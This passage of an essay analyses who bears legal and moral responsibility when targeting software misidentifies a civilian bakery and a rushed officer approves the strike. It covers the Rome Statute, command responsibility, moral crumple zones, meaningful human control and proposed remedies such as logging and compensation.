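Matthias explains in a footnote why adding a human checker is not a general solution. He gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility, but if experts were available, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". A similar problem arises with targeting software, which armies buy partly for its speed. Unlike a clinic without a pathologist, though, an army can sometimes assign more reviewers or attack fewer targets.

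### An officer with 180 approvals an hour

An invented case shows how the law would treat someone who is a supervisor in name only. An army uses software that proposes buildings to attack, and an officer must approve each one. Her commander has told her to review 180 an hour, or one every 20 seconds. She sees a map, a label and a confidence score. The software labels a bakery as a weapons store because lorries load there before dawn. She approves the attack, and it kills nine people. The army's tests had found that 5 per cent of the software's proposals were civilian buildings.

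The International Criminal Court tries war crimes under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. (The United States, Russia and Israel are not members.) Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

The most obvious charge is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The officer meant to approve the attack, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that she knew the building was civilian, and she believed it was a weapons store. Under Article 32, a factual mistake is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, so even a careless belief could lead to an acquittal.

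The supervisor would be easier to convict if recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, were enough. Lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for war crimes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and reports that the International Criminal Court confirmed this strict reading in the Katanga case. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in the 2003 Galić case, holding that a "wilful" attack on civilians could include a reckless one. The term "wilful" comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims.

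Even the broader standard would require proof that the officer was aware of the risk. If nobody had shown her the test results and she trusted the software, she was not aware of it. Automation bias can therefore help cause a mistaken attack and also protect the officer who approved it from a charge of recklessness.

The legal scholar Marta Bo examined this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). *Mens rea* is the guilty mind that a crime requires. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she found that in most cases, even a standard below direct intent could be too demanding to convict people who work with these weapons.

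A prosecutor might try arguing from the error rate instead. If a share *e* of the proposals are wrong and the officer approves *n* of them without catching any errors, then:

Chance of at least one wrong approval = 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Chance that one particular approval is wrong | Chance of at least one in an hour | Chance of at least one in an eight-hour shift |
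|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1% | 84% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 16% | 76% |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, an officer who knew the rate could be almost certain that she would approve an attack on a civilian building within the hour. Amoroso and colleagues made a similar argument about Lavender. The defence would reply that she is on trial for one attack, which had a 95 per cent chance of hitting a military target. It would add that the prosecutor's reasoning would make every general in a long war guilty, since some of their shells will certainly kill civilians by mistake. The defence would probably win, but the prosecutor's argument is stronger against the commander, who set the rate for the whole shift.

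To establish what the officer knew, a court would need a record of what she saw, how long each proposal stayed open, whether she had read the test results and how often she had refused. A log containing only her name and the word "approved" would omit most of this.

If she had instead been on the loop, with 20 seconds to veto each attack, a prosecutor would have to show that her failure to act amounted to the crime. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes Bo's work on this question, using the example of an anti-tank weapon that targets a bus full of civilians. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for an omission seems to apply only to crimes that require a result, such as a death. The Rome Statute punishes the act of directing the attack, whereas the equivalent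 crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury. So changing a supervisor's job from approving attacks to vetoing them may make a conviction less likely, even if she knows as much as before.

### The commander who set the rate

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, as Public.Law reproduces it, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crime, knew or "should have known" about it, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one for the officer. The standard is higher for a civilian superior, such as a minister demanding more targets, who must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it.

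Command responsibility is hard to apply here because it requires a crime by someone else. Rethinking SLIC notes that if a robot attacks civilians, its lack of a guilty mind may mean there was no crime for the commander to answer for. Likewise, if the human officer is innocent because she made an honest mistake, her innocence may also protect the commander who made that mistake likely.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly, but would then have to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge, and the commander had never heard of the bakery.

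The duty of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I fits the commander's conduct better. It binds those who plan or decide on an attack, and a commander who allows 20 seconds per building has decided how much verification each target gets. To prove a breach, someone would have to show that a longer check was feasible. They would need staff rotas, the number of targets waiting, evidence of whether the attack could have been delayed, and proof that the commander had received the test results. There might be no explicit order to use as evidence, because pressure for more targets can consist of quotas and shouting.

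A breach of Article 57 is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute. National military law can go further. In the United States, a court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for mere neglect, but other officers usually decide whether to bring such a charge.

### The developer, the reviewers and the state

The software company would probably reply that it had told the army about the errors. Sparrow thinks that a manufacturer who discloses a limitation passes the responsibility to those who use the weapon anyway. To blame the company, someone would have to prove that it hid a fault or was negligent in building or testing the software. The evidence would be in training data, internal tests and contracts, which the company may regard as trade secrets and the army may regard as military secrets.

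Civil courts may not help either. In 1992 a US appeals court rejected a lawsuit by relatives of the Flight 655 victims against the government and the companies that built Aegis, because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States may disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a weapon. If it does, a claimant would have to show that the review was inadequate, for example because nobody had tested whether an officer could catch errors while checking 180 proposed targets an hour. But the reviewers might have tested a careful procedure of 12 an hour that the commander later sped up. The duty falls on the state, and the article sets no penalty for a reviewer who does the job badly.

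States are responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. In the bakery case, the claimant could easily prove that the state's forces carried out the attack, but would also have to prove that the attack broke a rule, because a civilian's death does not by itself prove a violation. If the army had done everything feasible to check the building, the attack might be a lawful mistake, and the state might owe the families nothing.

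The families in the bakery may also have nowhere to bring a claim. States are generally immune in foreign courts from lawsuits over their military operations, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took its case over Flight 655 there and obtained a settlement, but the families would need a government willing to do this for them. The state they were accusing would also hold the evidence about whether a better check was feasible.

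### When the nearest person takes the blame

Criminal law may clear the officer, but her army and the press could still blame her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a system's failure on a human who had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

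One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make a serious mistake, but the control room's design encouraged it, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

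Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other planes. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

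Targeting procedures can have the same effect. If the rules require an officer to verify every target, any attack on a bakery is officially the officer's failure to verify, whether or not 20 seconds was enough time to check.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Media coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

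Elish writes about public blame in the United States more than about legal liability, and she doesn't think the public blames the operator every time. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had identified the software as the cause, so the press blamed the computer.

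In most of the military incidents, by contrast, including those involving Flight 655 and Nathan White's F/A-18, officials ultimately disciplined nobody. An army may have good reasons to protect an operator who followed her training. Punishing her could make other crews hesitate, and a trial could expose the training to criticism. A company, however, can sometimes protect its product by blaming one employee.

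Either outcome would be convenient for the commander in the bakery case. If his superiors blame the officer, they can treat the rate as irrelevant, and if they accept the attack as an unavoidable error, they have no reason to ask who chose it.

### Two conditions for control

Campaigners who call for "meaningful human control" want people to have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, which offer a way to look for responsibility beyond the person nearest to the attack.

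The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them, so that its behaviour would change if those facts were different. A program trained to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition. It did well on photographs only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as a drunk driver who is too impaired to avoid an accident but is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

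The process that selected the bakery fails the tracking condition. The lorries played the same part as the snow, and the officer had no information that could have corrected the mistake, so she would have approved the building whether it held flour or rockets. The condition applies to people and software together, so the army could meet it without changing the software, for instance by giving her a recent street photograph and time to look at it.

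Tracing gives a less clear result for the officer. If she knew the error rate and understood that the families could justly blame her, she satisfied both parts of the condition, though that understanding was of little use to her in the 20 seconds she had. If nobody had told her about the errors, she didn't satisfy it.

Her responsibility might go back to the start of the shift. Van den Hoven has argued that operators should check before they begin work whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A senior officer could reasonably be expected to refuse a job that leaves no time for checking, but that is a lot to ask of a junior officer whose commander has ordered the rate. Her position also differs from the drunk driver's, since nobody ordered him to drink. The commander had more time and authority. If he had read the test results and knew he would answer for the deaths, tracing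 places responsibility on him.

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. This commander is an example, because he seems morally responsible even though Article 28 probably doesn't cover him.

Sometimes nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each has half the understanding that tracing requires. Something similar may have happened with Maven, if staff expected it to flag old intelligence while its manufacturer considered data quality the government's job.

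An attack can meet the two conditions and still be unlawful, for example when a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians. The conditions also do not specify how responsive a system has to be, so they are more useful for deciding whom to investigate than whether to convict.

### Is the gap new?

Sceptics point out that commanders already answer for weapons they do not steer. An artillery officer cannot call back a shell, but is still responsible for the decision to fire it. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for commanders to answer for them in the same way. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks commanders can answer for later ones too, because the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument altogether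 and sees nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons.

The sceptics are largely right about today's weapons. The software in the bakery case had no aims of its own, and its errors were predictable enough for the army to measure them. People chose to buy it, use it and rush the checks. But distributing responsibility along the chain of command can leave each person with too small a share for anyone to pursue. Elish mentions this "problem of many hands" in the Therac-25 case, where so many programmers and executives were involved that it was hard to single out any of them.

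Civilian deaths can also go without anyone being prosecuted when people make all the important decisions. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, saying they had not known it was a hospital. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The requirement of intent protected people from prosecution for honest mistakes long before they relied on software. There is good reason for this requirement, because soldiers have to act on uncertain information, and few would do so if every error could send them to prison.

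But fast software can make an old problem much larger, as with Lavender's long list of names. At a 5 per cent error rate, the officer approves about nine wrong targets an hour. If each is an honest mistake, the law treats them separately, and the decision that produced them all may never be reviewed by a court.

The gap in the commander's accountability seems to come more from a lack of will and evidence than from a lack of law. A national court could try him for neglect if other officers brought a charge and someone had kept the records. Criminal law does have a gap in the officer's case, but it would be unjust to close it by convicting her for failing to do something she had no time to do.

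### Proposed repairs

Better logs are the easiest remedy. For each proposal, a log could record what the officer saw, how long she looked, whether she opened the underlying intelligence and who had set the pace. The logs could also show whether her review was catching errors. If 5 per cent of proposals were wrong and she caught half of those, she would refuse about 2.5 per cent of all proposals, and the chance of her refusing none of an hour's 180 proposals would be only about 1 per cent. An hour without a refusal would therefore be good evidence that the check was not working, and her commander could discover this before anyone died.

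Logs can also make a crumple zone worse if they record the officer's clicks in detail but not the pressure she was under. They are useful only if someone outside the unit can read them.

A second proposal is for states to make it an offence for a commander to impose a rate of approval that he knows, or should know, leaves no time for a feasible check. This would avoid the main problem with Article 28, because the commander's guilt would not depend on the officer's. A prosecutor would have to prove what rate the commander set, what the tests had shown and that a slower rate was feasible. The last requirement would protect the captain of a ship under missile attack, who may have no slower option. Commanders would object, fairly, that courts judge with hindsight, so the offence should depend on what the commander knew or should have known when he set the rate.

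The state could also pay compensation for every civilian it kills by mistake, without requiring proof of fault. Families would still have to prove that the attack happened and that the dead were civilians, but they would no longer need evidence that only the army has. Suppose a 15-minute check costs $10 in staff time and catches half of the errors that the 20-second check misses, and that each prevented attack saves two lives. At a 5 per cent error rate, each check saves 0.05 lives on average. Even at $5,000 a death, which is far too little for a life, that would save $250 in compensation. The saving gives the army a reason to check properly only if the payments come out of its own budget. A rich state might come to regard compensation as an ordinary cost of war. Compensation also doesn't tell families who decided to kill their relatives, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

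The last proposed fix is to give people a way back into the decision. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that states should build "reentry" controls into autonomous weapons and encourage people to use them. They cite the Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of incoming missiles, even though his computer rated it as highly reliable.

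They add that commanders who cannot turn a weapon off cannot be held responsible for what it does when it goes wrong. If this were a general rule, a commander could escape responsibility by choosing a weapon without an off switch. It would be better to hold him responsible for that choice, as tracing would.

Jensen and Sharp would also penalise someone who intervenes without justification and makes things worse. That is reasonable in itself, but it could add to the fear of blame that Amoroso and colleagues saw as a reason officers deferred to Lavender. The army should therefore also penalise people who follow the machine without justification.

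The officer in the bakery case already had the authority to refuse any of the 180 proposals. The authority to pause the whole queue whenever proposals came too fast for her to check would have helped her more. The commander could still order her to resume, but the order would go on record under his name.
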